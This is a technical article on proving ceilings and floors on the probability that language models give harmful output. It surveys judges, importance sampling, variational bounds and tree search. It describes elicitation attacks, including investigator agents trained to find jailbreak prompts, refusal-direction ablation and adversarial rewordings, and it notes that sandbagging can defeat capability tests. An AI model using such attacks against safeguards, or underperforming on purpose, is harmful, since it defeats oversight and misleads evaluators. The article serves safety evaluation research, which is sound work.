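# Certified upper bounds on hazardous behaviour in AI models

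## What an upper bound on harmful behaviour has to state

An upper bound on harmful behaviour, or ceiling, is a claim that an AI model's harmful output, or its ability to carry out a hazardous task, is at most a stated amount. A lower bound, or floor, is a claim that it is at least a stated amount. Decisions about releasing new models often depend on ceilings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Ruling out such a risk means proving a ceiling on it. Proving a ceiling for a language model first requires defining several things, beginning with the probability of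 an output.

### How a language model produces an output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the procedure draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

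The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of everything before it:

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Pr(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make an answer with probability 0.01. A long answer has a tiny probability even when every token is likely. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each, for example, make an answer with probability of about 0.00003. A harmful answer can therefore be a real risk even if every wording of it is improbable, because the probabilities of a huge number of wordings add up.

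The sampling settings change these numbers. A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Top-K sampling sets the probability of all but the K most likely tokens to zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

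Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If only the final answer counts as output, its probability is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could have led to it. This makes the probability harder to calculate but doesn't change the principle.

### The harm probability and its judge

A judge is whatever labels an output harmful or harmless: a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The harm probability of a prompt is the total probability of all the outputs that the judge labels harmful:

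$$p(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{judge labels } y \text{ harmful}} \Pr(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum exactly. Each term is easy to compute, but for a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and answers of up to $L$ tokens there are on the order of $|V|^L$ terms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens per answer, that is about $10^{640}$ answers, and the judge would have to label every one.

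The judge is part of the definition of $p$, so a different judge gives a different $p$. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied different judges to the same outputs from two models. On the same 520 answers from Llama 3, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark counted 1.9% as harmful and OpenAI's moderation tool counted 7.7%. The paper's first author, acting as the human annotator, counted 5.0%. The rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

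Some of these gaps come from errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions bombs, and others from different ideas of harm. One judge may count any answer that complies with the request as a successful attack, while another counts only answers that could plausibly hurt somebody. An obviously absurd fake news story meets the first criterion but not the second. Researchers often don't state how they define harm. Of the 76 papers on adversarial testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none.

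For an upper bound, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number. False alarms make the bound higher than necessary but leave it valid, while missed harm can make it too low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits automated judges on 6,642 answers, mostly from models under attack, all of which a first automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers found 5,205 of them harmless, and on a balanced subset the four audited judges did little better than chance on average. The audit cannot show how much harm the first judge missed, because its human labels cover only flagged answers. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the truly harmful outputs, an upper bound $u$ on the rate of flagged outputs gives a bound of only $u/s$ on the rate of harmful ones. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers that the annotator had labelled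 harmful. At that rate, a bound of 1% becomes about 1.8%, though 48 answers labelled by one person are weak evidence for the correction.

### One prompt, the average prompt and the worst prompt

People use "the probability of harmful output" for three quantities that can differ enormously:

- **For one prompt:** $p(x)$, the chance that this particular prompt gets a harmful answer.
- **On average:** the mean of $p(x)$ over a distribution of prompts, for instance the requests that users send in a week.
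- **At worst:** the largest $p(x)$ over all prompts in some set, including prompts that an attacker designs.

An upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer to the worst prompt in a set also holds for the average over that set, but a bound on the average can be far below the worst case. If the average is one in a million, one prompt in a million could still get a harmful answer every time, and an attacker needs only that prompt.

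A small $p(x)$ for one prompt does not imply a small $p(x)$ for similar prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without designing the rewordings as attacks. For one request in the hate-speech category, the estimated harm probability of the model Phi-4 was about $10^{-6}$ in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewording. These are estimates, not certificates (bounds with a proof), but the gap of five orders of magnitude would remain large even if the estimates were off by a wide margin.

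The same experiments show that a single answer is a poor guide to $p(x)$. When Angell and colleagues took one greedy answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that rise may come from judging errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will flag about one per request at this sample size. The judge here came from StrongREJECT, which also supplied the first judge in the audit described above, the one that flagged answers too readily.

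Probabilities this small matter because of the number of queries. Suppose $p = 10^{-6}$ and users send a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful outputs is $10^6 \times 10^{-6} = 1$ per day. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

In a footnote with the same figures, Angell and colleagues put this chance at 1, but $np$ approximates the chance of at least one event only when it is far below 1. It does give the correct expected count, which is more useful because, for a given $n$, it depends only on the average harm probability and does not require independence. At a billion queries a day, the expected count rises to a thousand. Keeping the daily chance of any harmful output below 1% at a million queries would require $p$ to be under about $10^{-8}$.

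### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The harm probability measures a propensity, which is how often a model does something in given conditions. A capability is what the model can do when pushed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a capability philosophically, as a task the system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has providers examine both propensities and capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

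A low propensity can sit on top of a high capability. Wan and colleagues compared two ways of attacking the same models. One appends a machine-optimised string to the request, and by the human labels it succeeded about 5% of the time. The other edits out of the model's internal activity a single direction associated with refusing. All eight judges found far more harm after the edit, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. A ceiling of 10% on harmful answers to the first attack would have been true and would have given no protection at all against somebody able to make the edit. (Compliance is not quite competence either: a model can comply with a request and give steps that would not work.)

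A weak model may also look well behaved only because it doesn't know enough to give a usable answer to a dangerous technical question. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, warn that tests of propensity also measure capability whenever their questions vary in difficulty, and they wrote deliberately easy questions to separate the two. They also object to summarising a propensity as a single rate, because the rate depends on the mixture of situations in the test. The same objection applies to any average harm probability, so a claim about one should specify the mixture.

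### Proofs of floors and ceilings

Some bounds hold with certainty, while others hold at a stated confidence level. If the target model, meaning the model under study, gives an output a probability of 0.001, and the judge labels that output harmful, then $p(x)$ is certain to be at least 0.001. A method with 95% confidence uses random samples and produces a correct bound in at least 95% of repetitions, so any particular bound may be wrong. Nazeri and colleagues report both kinds for a prompt about an explosive, with a short word list as judge and a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, enough for about a dozen sampled answers. At temperature 1.0 with K set to 10, their search of likely continuations gave a certain lower bound of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Plain sampling found no harmful outputs and gave an upper bound of 0.264, from a 95% confidence interval, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude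 above the lower bound.

The gap is so wide because a lower bound is easier to prove than an upper bound. One harmful output proves a lower bound equal to its own probability, however it was found, and each further one adds its probability to the total. An upper bound also has to account for the outputs nobody has seen. Proving with certainty that $p(x)$ is at most $u$ means proving that harmless outputs make up at least $1-u$ of the probability, and listing them is hopeless when each contributes almost nothing. Nazeri and colleagues treat an answer as harmful once its opening is harmful, whatever follows, so a single harmful opening adds the probability of all its continuations to the lower bound at once. This shortcut doesn't work for harmless openings, because the next token may make the answer harmful.

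Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. Random sampling can still give an upper bound, though often a loose one, on the average probability of harm under fixed conditions. The difficulty arises when the bound has to cover every prompt or every way of eliciting a behaviour or capability.

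*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalises the argument for capabilities. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw, and more, can ignore the extra ones and answer as a cruder model would, but a model that cannot tell two inputs apart cannot fake the difference. Passing a test therefore puts a lower bound on a model's discernment but no upper bound, because behaviour alone cannot expose a perfect imitation of a weaker model. The theorem leaves open whether a real model could compute such an imitation. Still, anyone who argues from test scores alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that it was not sandbagging, that is, performing below its true ability.

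### What has to be in the claim

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to risk. A numerical ceiling needs most of this and a confidence level besides:

- **The model and its sampling settings.** "The model" can mean the bare weights or, as Mahran points out, the deployed system with its prompt template, tools and decoding procedure. A ceiling for a chatbot with an output filter does not cover the same weights without one.
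- **The judge**, down to its version, its instructions and its cutoff.
- **The inputs:** one prompt, a named distribution, or every prompt in a stated set. Only the last gives a worst-case bound.
- **The elicitation allowed**, meaning the effort, by prompting, tools or further training, to bring a behaviour out. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats this effort as a guard against underestimating what models can do.
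- **The confidence:** certainty, or a stated level together with the sampling assumptions behind it.

A complete upper bound might then state, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a named classifier scoring the model's answer 3 or more out of 5 is at most $10^{-4}$. It would specify that this applies to version 3 of the model, without fine-tuning, at temperature 1.0 with no top-K limit and no output filter. It would also specify that the prompts are single prompts drawn at random from last month's traffic, with no search for adversarial prompts. If the operator raises the temperature or users start sharing adversarial prompts, the bound is no longer proven.

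## Why variational and likelihood bounds show only that harm is at least so likely

One harmful output is enough to prove a lower bound on the harm probability $p$, but finding one by sampling from the target model takes about $1/p$ answers on average, or a million when $p = 10^{-6}$. Researchers can shorten the search by sampling from a different distribution in which harmful answers are common, such as the same model without its safety training, and then correcting for the change of distribution. The correction is exact, but the bounds derived from it are all lower bounds.

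### From a proposal distribution to a lower bound

Fix a prompt. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the target model gives output $y$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels $y$ harmful and 0 if not, so that $p = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y)$. Let $Q(y)$ be the proposal distribution, the one that researchers sample from in place of the target model. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(y)$ gives

$$p = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[w(y)\,h(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

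The ratio $w(y)$ is the importance weight. An output that the proposal $Q$ produces a thousand times as often as $P$ does gets a weight of 1/1000, which cancels the excess. The identity holds only if $Q$ can produce every harmful output that $P$ can. Otherwise, the right-hand side is the total probability under $P$ of only the harmful outputs that $Q$ can produce, which is less than $p$.

For long texts the weights vary over many orders of magnitude, and an average of a few of them is erratic. Logarithms are easier to handle. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

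$$\log p = \log \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[w(y)\,h(y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log P(y) + \log h(y) - \log Q(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Methods that adjust $Q$ to push it as high as possible are called variational.

The distance between the ELBO and $\log p$ has an exact form. Let $P_H(y) = P(y)\,h(y)/p$ be the distribution of the target model's outputs given that they are harmful. Substituting $p\,P_H(y)$ for $P(y)\,h(y)$ gives

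$$\text{ELBO} = \log p - \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log \frac{Q(y)}{P_H(y)}\right] = \log p - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_H)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The ELBO therefore equals $\log p$ when the proposal produces harmful outputs in the same relative proportions as the target model, and is otherwise too low. The size of the gap is unknown, because calculating the divergence requires $P_H$, which depends on the unknown $p$.

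A yes/no judge causes a further problem. If $y$ is harmless, $\log h(y)$ is $\log 0$, or minus infinity. A single harmless output with any probability at all under $Q$ drags the whole average down to minus infinity, and the floor on $p$ becomes zero. A proposal that produces harmful answers 99% of the time is no use in this form. The remedy is to discard the harmless samples and adjust for having done so. If the proposal produces harmful outputs with probability $a$, those outputs on their own have the distribution $Q(y)/a$, and the bound becomes

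$$\log p \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log P(y) - \log Q(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ harmful}\big] + \log a$$

The term $\log a$ is negative, so omitting it makes the lower bound on the probability of harm too high. When half the proposal's answers are harmful, the bound is twice as high as it should be.

These averages run over all possible outputs, so in practice they also have to be estimated from samples. This is a mild problem for lower bounds. The mean of any number of sampled values $w(y)\,h(y)$ has an expectation of at most $p$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20p$ in at most 5% of repetitions. One twentieth of the sample mean is therefore a lower bound on $p$ with at least 95% confidence, whatever the proposal distribution. No such rule gives an upper bound, because the mean can fall far below $p$ in almost every repetition.

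### A model with two harmful outputs

Suppose that a model has exactly two harmful outputs, A with probability 0.004 and B with probability 0.001, so that $p = 0.005$. A proposal that produces each of them half the time gives the floor

$$\exp\left(\tfrac12 \log\tfrac{0.004}{0.5} + \tfrac12 \log\tfrac{0.001}{0.5}\right) = \sqrt{0.008 \times 0.002} = 0.004$$

Other proposals give other floors for the same model:

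| Share of A | Share of B | Share of harmless outputs | Floor on $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.001 |
| 79% | 20% | 1% | 0 |

The 80/20 proposal matches the model's proportions and recovers $p$ exactly. The even split covers both outputs but gives no higher a bound than a proposal that covers only A. In the last row, discarding the harmless 1% and adding $\log a$ restores the lower bound to almost exactly 0.005.

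If the model also has a third harmful output, C, with probability 0.3, which none of these proposals can produce, the harm probability rises from 0.005 to 0.305, but every floor in the table stays the same. The ELBO depends on the target model only through the outputs that the proposal can produce, so two models that assign the same probabilities to those outputs get the same floor, however much they differ elsewhere. If the proposal can produce C, but only once in a million draws, the importance-sampling identity then holds exactly, but a thousand samples will almost certainly miss C and give an estimate of about 0.005 for $p$.

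A lower bound of 0.001 on the probability of harm may come from a safe model or from a poor search. For the same reason, lower bounds cannot be used to rank models. If one model's bound is a hundredth of another's, the first model may be safer, or its proposal distribution may fit it less well.

### The propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses an ELBO of this kind to train investigator agents, which are language models that search for prompts that make other models misbehave. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigators to imitate the distribution of prompts that would lead to a given behaviour. In June 2025 Neil Chowdhury of Transluce announced a new training signal, the propensity bound (PRBO), and described it as a variational lower bound on the probability that a model shows a target behaviour.

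The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn high rewards. Rare behaviours give the agents almost nothing to learn from. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If the target model answers every prompt in the group harmlessly, all the rewards are zero, and so are their differences from the average. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that Transluce samples answers from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward.

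The bound also has to cope with grades, because many behaviours are a matter of degree. Let $f(x,y)$ be a positive grade for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with 1 as the top mark, and let $F(x)$ be the target model's average grade on that prompt. Jensen's inequality works for $f$ just as it does for $h$:

$$\log F(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[\log f(x,y) + \log P(y \mid x) - \log Q(y \mid x)\big]$$

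*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses PRBO to train its own investigator with GRPO, and describes the reward for a sampled answer as having the same two parts: a score for how well the answer meets the criteria (here $\log f$) and a correction for how likely the answer is under the target model relative to the proposal. The target model and the proposal stay fixed while the investigator's prompts change. Suppose a new prompt raises the probability of a high-scoring answer from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. The reward rises by $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, although someone sampling from the target model would see no harmful answer before or after the change.

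Once the prompts begin to work, the target model's own answers also become informative, so *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* includes one of them in each reward. The grade of that answer and the weighted grade of the proposal's answer are both unbiased estimates of $F(x)$. The reward is the logarithm of their average, so its expected value is at most $\log F(x)$. If one of the two grades is negligible, averaging lowers the reward by $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ compared with using the other alone, which is little when rewards can differ by tens.

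Grades remove the problem of minus infinity, at a price. If the lowest mark is 0.01, a mediocre answer costs the bound only $\log 0.01 \approx -4.6$, but a perfectly harmless model now has an average grade of 0.01, and any floor below that is empty. An average grade also mixes frequency with severity. According to a summary of the work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page of employer profiles from the mathematics channel, PRBO is a lower bound on "how often and how much" answers meet the criteria. An average of 0.01 could mean that 1% of answers earn full marks, or that 20% earn a mark of 0.05. Anyone who wants a harm probability has to choose a cutoff $t$. If the average grade is at least $b$, the share of answers graded $t$ or higher is at least

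$$\frac{b - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only when $b$ is greater than $t$. For rare behaviour it never is, so a floor on the average grade gives no floor on the frequency of seriously harmful answers unless the milder ones get a mark near zero.

Transluce ran its agents against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to a summary from 3Blue1Brown, the agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case that Transluce publicised, Qwen 2.5 14B endorsed self-injury as a remedy for writer's block. All of these models have openly available weights, which matters because the bound needs $P(y \mid x)$ for a text that the target model did not write, and outsiders usually cannot get that probability for a closed model.

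A lower bound on the probability of harm for a prompt that an agent has found also holds for the worst prompt, but it implies very little about the average across prompts. Schwettmann similarly notes that these techniques find situations in which a behaviour might occur but do not show how likely those situations are in real use. If an investigator selects the best of thousands of prompts using one noisy sample each, the estimate for the selected prompt is likely to be too high, so a reliable lower bound for that prompt needs fresh samples.

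### Adding up the harmful outputs that a search has found

Researchers who can list harmful outputs and compute each one's probability don't need the ELBO, because they can add up the probabilities. The sum is certain to be a lower bound on the probability of harm, and by Jensen's inequality it is at least as high as the bound from any proposal confined to the same outputs. In the example above, finding A and B gives a bound of 0.005, whether or not the search found them equally often.

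Nazeri and colleagues built a search around this sum. They picture all possible answers as a tree in which each node is an opening and each branch adds a token. Before the search they sample 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers from an unrestricted model and compute the average difference between the internal activations that the two groups produce. This gives a direction associated with harm. The search then repeats the following steps:

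1. Pick the most promising opening so far, by a score that multiplies its probability by a measure of how closely its activations line up with the harm direction.
2. Compute the target model's probabilities for the next token, and extend the opening by each of the K most likely ones.
3. Pass each extended opening to the judge. If it is harmful, add its probability to the floor and stop exploring that branch. If it is harmless, keep it as a candidate.

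Once the program has used half its token budget, it switches to extending the best candidates with their most likely next tokens until they turn harmful or reach 128 tokens.

The harm direction has no guarantee behind it and does not need one. It affects only where the program looks, so a useless direction would lower the floor without making it false. The sum is valid because no two harmful openings on the list share a continuation, which rules out counting any answer twice. (The printed pseudocode for the second half of the budget never takes a finished opening off the list of candidates. Code that followed it to the letter would add the same harm again with every further token. With about 500 tokens in that half, the floor could be too high by a factor of up to about 500.)

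Nazeri and colleagues report seven experiments, including the explosives test described earlier, all with the same token budget for both methods. The sampling bounds are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to turn a count of harmful samples into a range for $p$. These are the results at temperature 1.0 with K set to 20:

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Tree-search floor | Sampling floor | Sampling ceiling |
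|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosive | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosive | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi intrusion | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosive | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank robbery | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.0006 | 0.131 |
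| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi intrusion | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.027 | 0.235 |

In the first five rows, the tree search proves that harm is possible even though sampling finds no harmful answers. For Llama 3.2 3B and the explosive, $p$ lies between $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and 0.052, a range of five orders of magnitude. At a million queries a day, the lower end would mean a harmful answer every two or three days, and the upper end would mean more than 50,000 a day.

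The last row shows most clearly that a low floor can come from a poor search. In that row, 10% of the sampled answers were harmful, and the sampling floor of 0.027 is more than thirteen orders of magnitude above the tree-search floor of $6 \times 10^{-16}$. A reader who saw only the tree-search floor might think the model extremely safe. The gap is probably due to the length of the answers. The harmful answers that the paper prints for this prompt open with a long disclaimer, which the model can word in many ways, so a search that follows only a few wordings to the end finds almost none of the total probability of harm. Sampling does better whenever $p$ is large enough for a few dozen answers to include a harmful one. The two methods can be combined, because the tree-search floor is certain and the sampling floor holds with 95% confidence, so the larger of the two also holds with 95% confidence.

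The search settings can matter just as much. For Llama 3.1 8B and the explosive, raising K from 10 to 20 lifted the tree-search floor from $10^{-17}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$. K also limits the tokens the model may produce, so we can't tell from the floors alone whether the true harm probability rose or the search found a better branch.

The comparison at equal budgets also somewhat favours the tree search. Each new opening requires a pass through the model to get the activations for scoring, as well as a call to the judge, but the pseudocode counts neither towards the budget. With K at 20, a search that expands 500 openings calls the judge about 10,000 times. Those calls take almost no time when the judge is a word list, as it was in six of the seven experiments, but would take much longer with a neural classifier or a human. (The paper doesn't specify the judge for the seventh, the robbery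 prompt with Llama 3.2 3B.)

Using word lists to detect harm also makes the floors less informative. False alarms are a more serious error for a floor than for a ceiling, because counting harmless responses as harmful can make the floor too high. The list for the robbery prompt with Llama 3.1 8B includes "fire" and "gun", so a refusal that warns about guns would count as harmful. The results therefore establish a floor only on the probability that the listed words appear. A floor on the probability of usable instructions would need a judge that recognises such instructions.

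### Diffusion language models

The tree search and PRBO both need the exact probability of a given text. Models that write from left to right provide it as a product of token probabilities, but diffusion language models do not. A masked diffusion model, the most common kind of open-source diffusion model, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) lists releases from Inception, Google and NVIDIA among current diffusion models, so these models are no longer confined to research.

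The same text can come about through many orders of filling in, and its probability is a sum over all of them. For $L$ tokens there are more than $L!$ orders, which is far too many to add up. Developers use an ELBO instead. If the model fills in positions one at a time in a random order $\sigma$, then

$$\log P(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P\big(y_{\sigma_t} \mid \text{tokens already filled in}\big)\right]$$

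Papers usually report the ELBO with its sign reversed, as an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. The phrase "upper bound" can mislead here, because the ELBO bounds the probability of the text only from below. A harmful text with a negative log-likelihood of at most 20 has a probability of at least $e^{-20}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but its probability could still be 0.1.

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out a second defect. The ELBO assumes that positions are filled in a random order, but the leading open models follow a fixed rule, such as filling in the positions they are most confident about first. The ELBO therefore describes a different sampler from the one these models use. Kuleshov and colleagues likewise report that every open-source diffusion model uses heuristics of this sort.

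Suppose a model produces a two-token text with probability 0.08 when it fills in the tokens from left to right, and 0.02 when it fills them in from right to left. The two can differ because a trained network's predictions need not agree across orders. Choosing the order at random gives the average, 0.05, and the ELBO gives $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.02} = 0.04$, which is a correct lower bound for random filling. But if the deployed rule goes from right to left, the true probability is 0.02, half the ELBO's value. The standard ELBO is therefore not reliable even as a lower bound for a model with a fixed rule.

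Turok and colleagues prove that the fixed rule also reduces the sum to a single term, because every order except the one the rule produces has probability zero. To score a text, one replays the generation with the text's own tokens in place of sampled ones and adds up their log-probabilities. This takes no more passes through the model than generating the text would.

Their measurements show how far the ELBO can be from the exact calculation. They use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more probable text. For LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, the ELBO gave an upper bound of 85.17 on the perplexity of a set of news articles, and the exact calculation gave 78.91. This 8% difference per token compounds, so over 100 tokens the exact probability is typically about 2,000 times the ELBO's value. On Wikipedia text, the corresponding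 perplexities were 15.29 and 14.50, which makes the factor about 200. These factors combine the slack in Jensen's inequality with the change of order, and they are averages over ordinary text, so the gap for a particular harmful answer could be much larger or in the opposite direction.

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, call the ELBO a tight and practically effective substitute for the likelihood. They use it for training, where a consistent error may matter little. A safety bound can tolerate less error, because an error of a few percent per token grows with the length of the text. Ou and colleagues also warn that the ELBO is valid only for a whole sequence and that its token-by-token parts are not conditional probabilities. A tree search therefore cannot use those parts as branch probabilities.

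With the exact likelihood from *DUEL*, researchers can again list harmful texts and add up their probabilities to get a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harmful output. A tree search should also work if its nodes are partly filled texts instead of openings. But the theorem covers only samplers that never change a token after filling it in. Kuleshov and colleagues describe LLaDA and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion as able to blank out and redo earlier choices, and Google's Gemma Diffusion as able to revise any token at any step. The exact calculation, as it stands, does not apply to such samplers.

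Diffusion models can also invalidate a floor when they serve as the proposal. The variational bound contains $\log P(y) - \log Q(y)$. Replacing $\log P(y)$ with a lower value, such as a valid ELBO for the deployed sampler, keeps the floor valid because it can only reduce the result. But a lower value for $\log Q(y)$ raises the result, possibly above $\log p$, so the floor is no longer proven. A diffusion model can therefore serve as the proposal only if its likelihood can be computed exactly or has an evidence upper bound, which $\log Q(y)$ never exceeds.

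## When variational methods can give an upper bound

Jensen's inequality turns the importance-sampling identity into a lower bound on the harm probability $p$ because the logarithm curves downwards. For a function that curves upwards, such as the square, the inequality reverses and gives an evidence upper bound. In principle, this bound is as easy to obtain as the ELBO, since both use a target model, a proposal distribution and a judge.

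### The chi-squared and Rényi bounds

The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Since $p$ is the average of $w(y)\,h(y)$ over outputs from the proposal $Q$, and $h(y)$ is always 0 or 1,

$$p \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[w(y)^2\,h(y)\big]} \;=\; p\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(P_H \,\|\, Q)}$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(P_H \,\|\, Q)$ is another measure of how far the proposal $Q$ is from $P_H$, the distribution of the target model's harmful outputs. When the two match, the divergence is zero and the bound equals $p$. *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization* (Dieng, Tran and colleagues, 2016) calls the logarithm of this bound the CUBO, for "χ upper bound".

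Any power $n$ above 1 works as well as the square:

$$p \;\le\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[w(y)^n\,h(y)\big]\Big)^{1/n}$$

*Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) derives the same family of bounds from the Rényi divergences, which are indexed by a number $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1 - n$ converts between the two versions, and negative values of $\alpha$ give upper bounds. Dieng and colleagues prove that the bound never gets looser as $n$ falls towards 1, where it equals $p$. As $n$ grows, the bound approaches the largest importance weight of any harmful output.

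These bounds hold for any target model and any judge. A harmless sample adds zero to the average, whereas it makes the ELBO minus infinity. Together with the ELBO, they also limit the unknown gap that makes a lower bound hard to interpret. In the toy model with two harmful outputs, A with probability 0.004 and B with probability 0.001, the even-split proposal gives a lower bound of 0.004 and a chi-squared upper bound of 0.0058. The true value is 0.005. Dieng and colleagues computed both bounds for a standard statistical classifier on two real datasets and on synthetic data with a known answer. On the synthetic data, the gap closed after a few rounds of fitting.

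The upper bound requires a proposal that can produce every harmful output the target model can. If the toy model has a third harmful output with probability 0.3 that the proposal never produces, the divergence is infinite, and so is the true bound. But an average over the proposal's outputs misses the third output and still gives 0.0058, even though $p$ is 0.305.

### Why an estimated upper bound can fall below the truth

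Full coverage is not enough either, because the average runs over far too many outputs to compute and researchers have to estimate it from samples. Suppose the proposal for the toy model produces A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. It covers both harmful outputs, and the exact bound is valid but loose:

$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.4^2 + 0.99 \times \left(\tfrac{0.001}{0.99}\right)^2} \approx 0.04$$

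Nearly all of this comes from A, whose weight is $0.004/0.01 = 0.4$. Fifty draws from the proposal miss A with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, and the estimate then rests on B alone:

| Times A appears in 50 draws | Chance | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.057 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.080 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 0.098 or more |

So in most repetitions the supposed upper bound is a fifth of the true harm probability. Li and Turner prove that sampling biases the logarithm of the bound downwards, towards the ELBO. With a single draw, its expected value is exactly the ELBO. With 50 draws in this example, the logarithms average $\log 0.0051$, almost the same as $\log p$. More samples shrink the bias, but with any finite number the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Li and Turner accept this because they want to fit statistical models, where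 an accurate approximation is more useful than a guaranteed bound. *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas* (2026) also notes the bias, and mentions work since Li and Turner's that uses the expected value of a sampled Rényi bound as a lower bound.

Dieng and colleagues point out that lower bounds don't have this problem, since the sampled version of a lower bound is still a lower bound on average. They remove the bias by dropping the logarithm and estimating the average of $w^n$ directly. This makes the training procedure sound, but it doesn't produce a certificate. In the example, the average of the squared weights is 0.0016, and the unbiased estimate is about 0.000001 in 60% of repetitions, with rare, very large values making up the difference.

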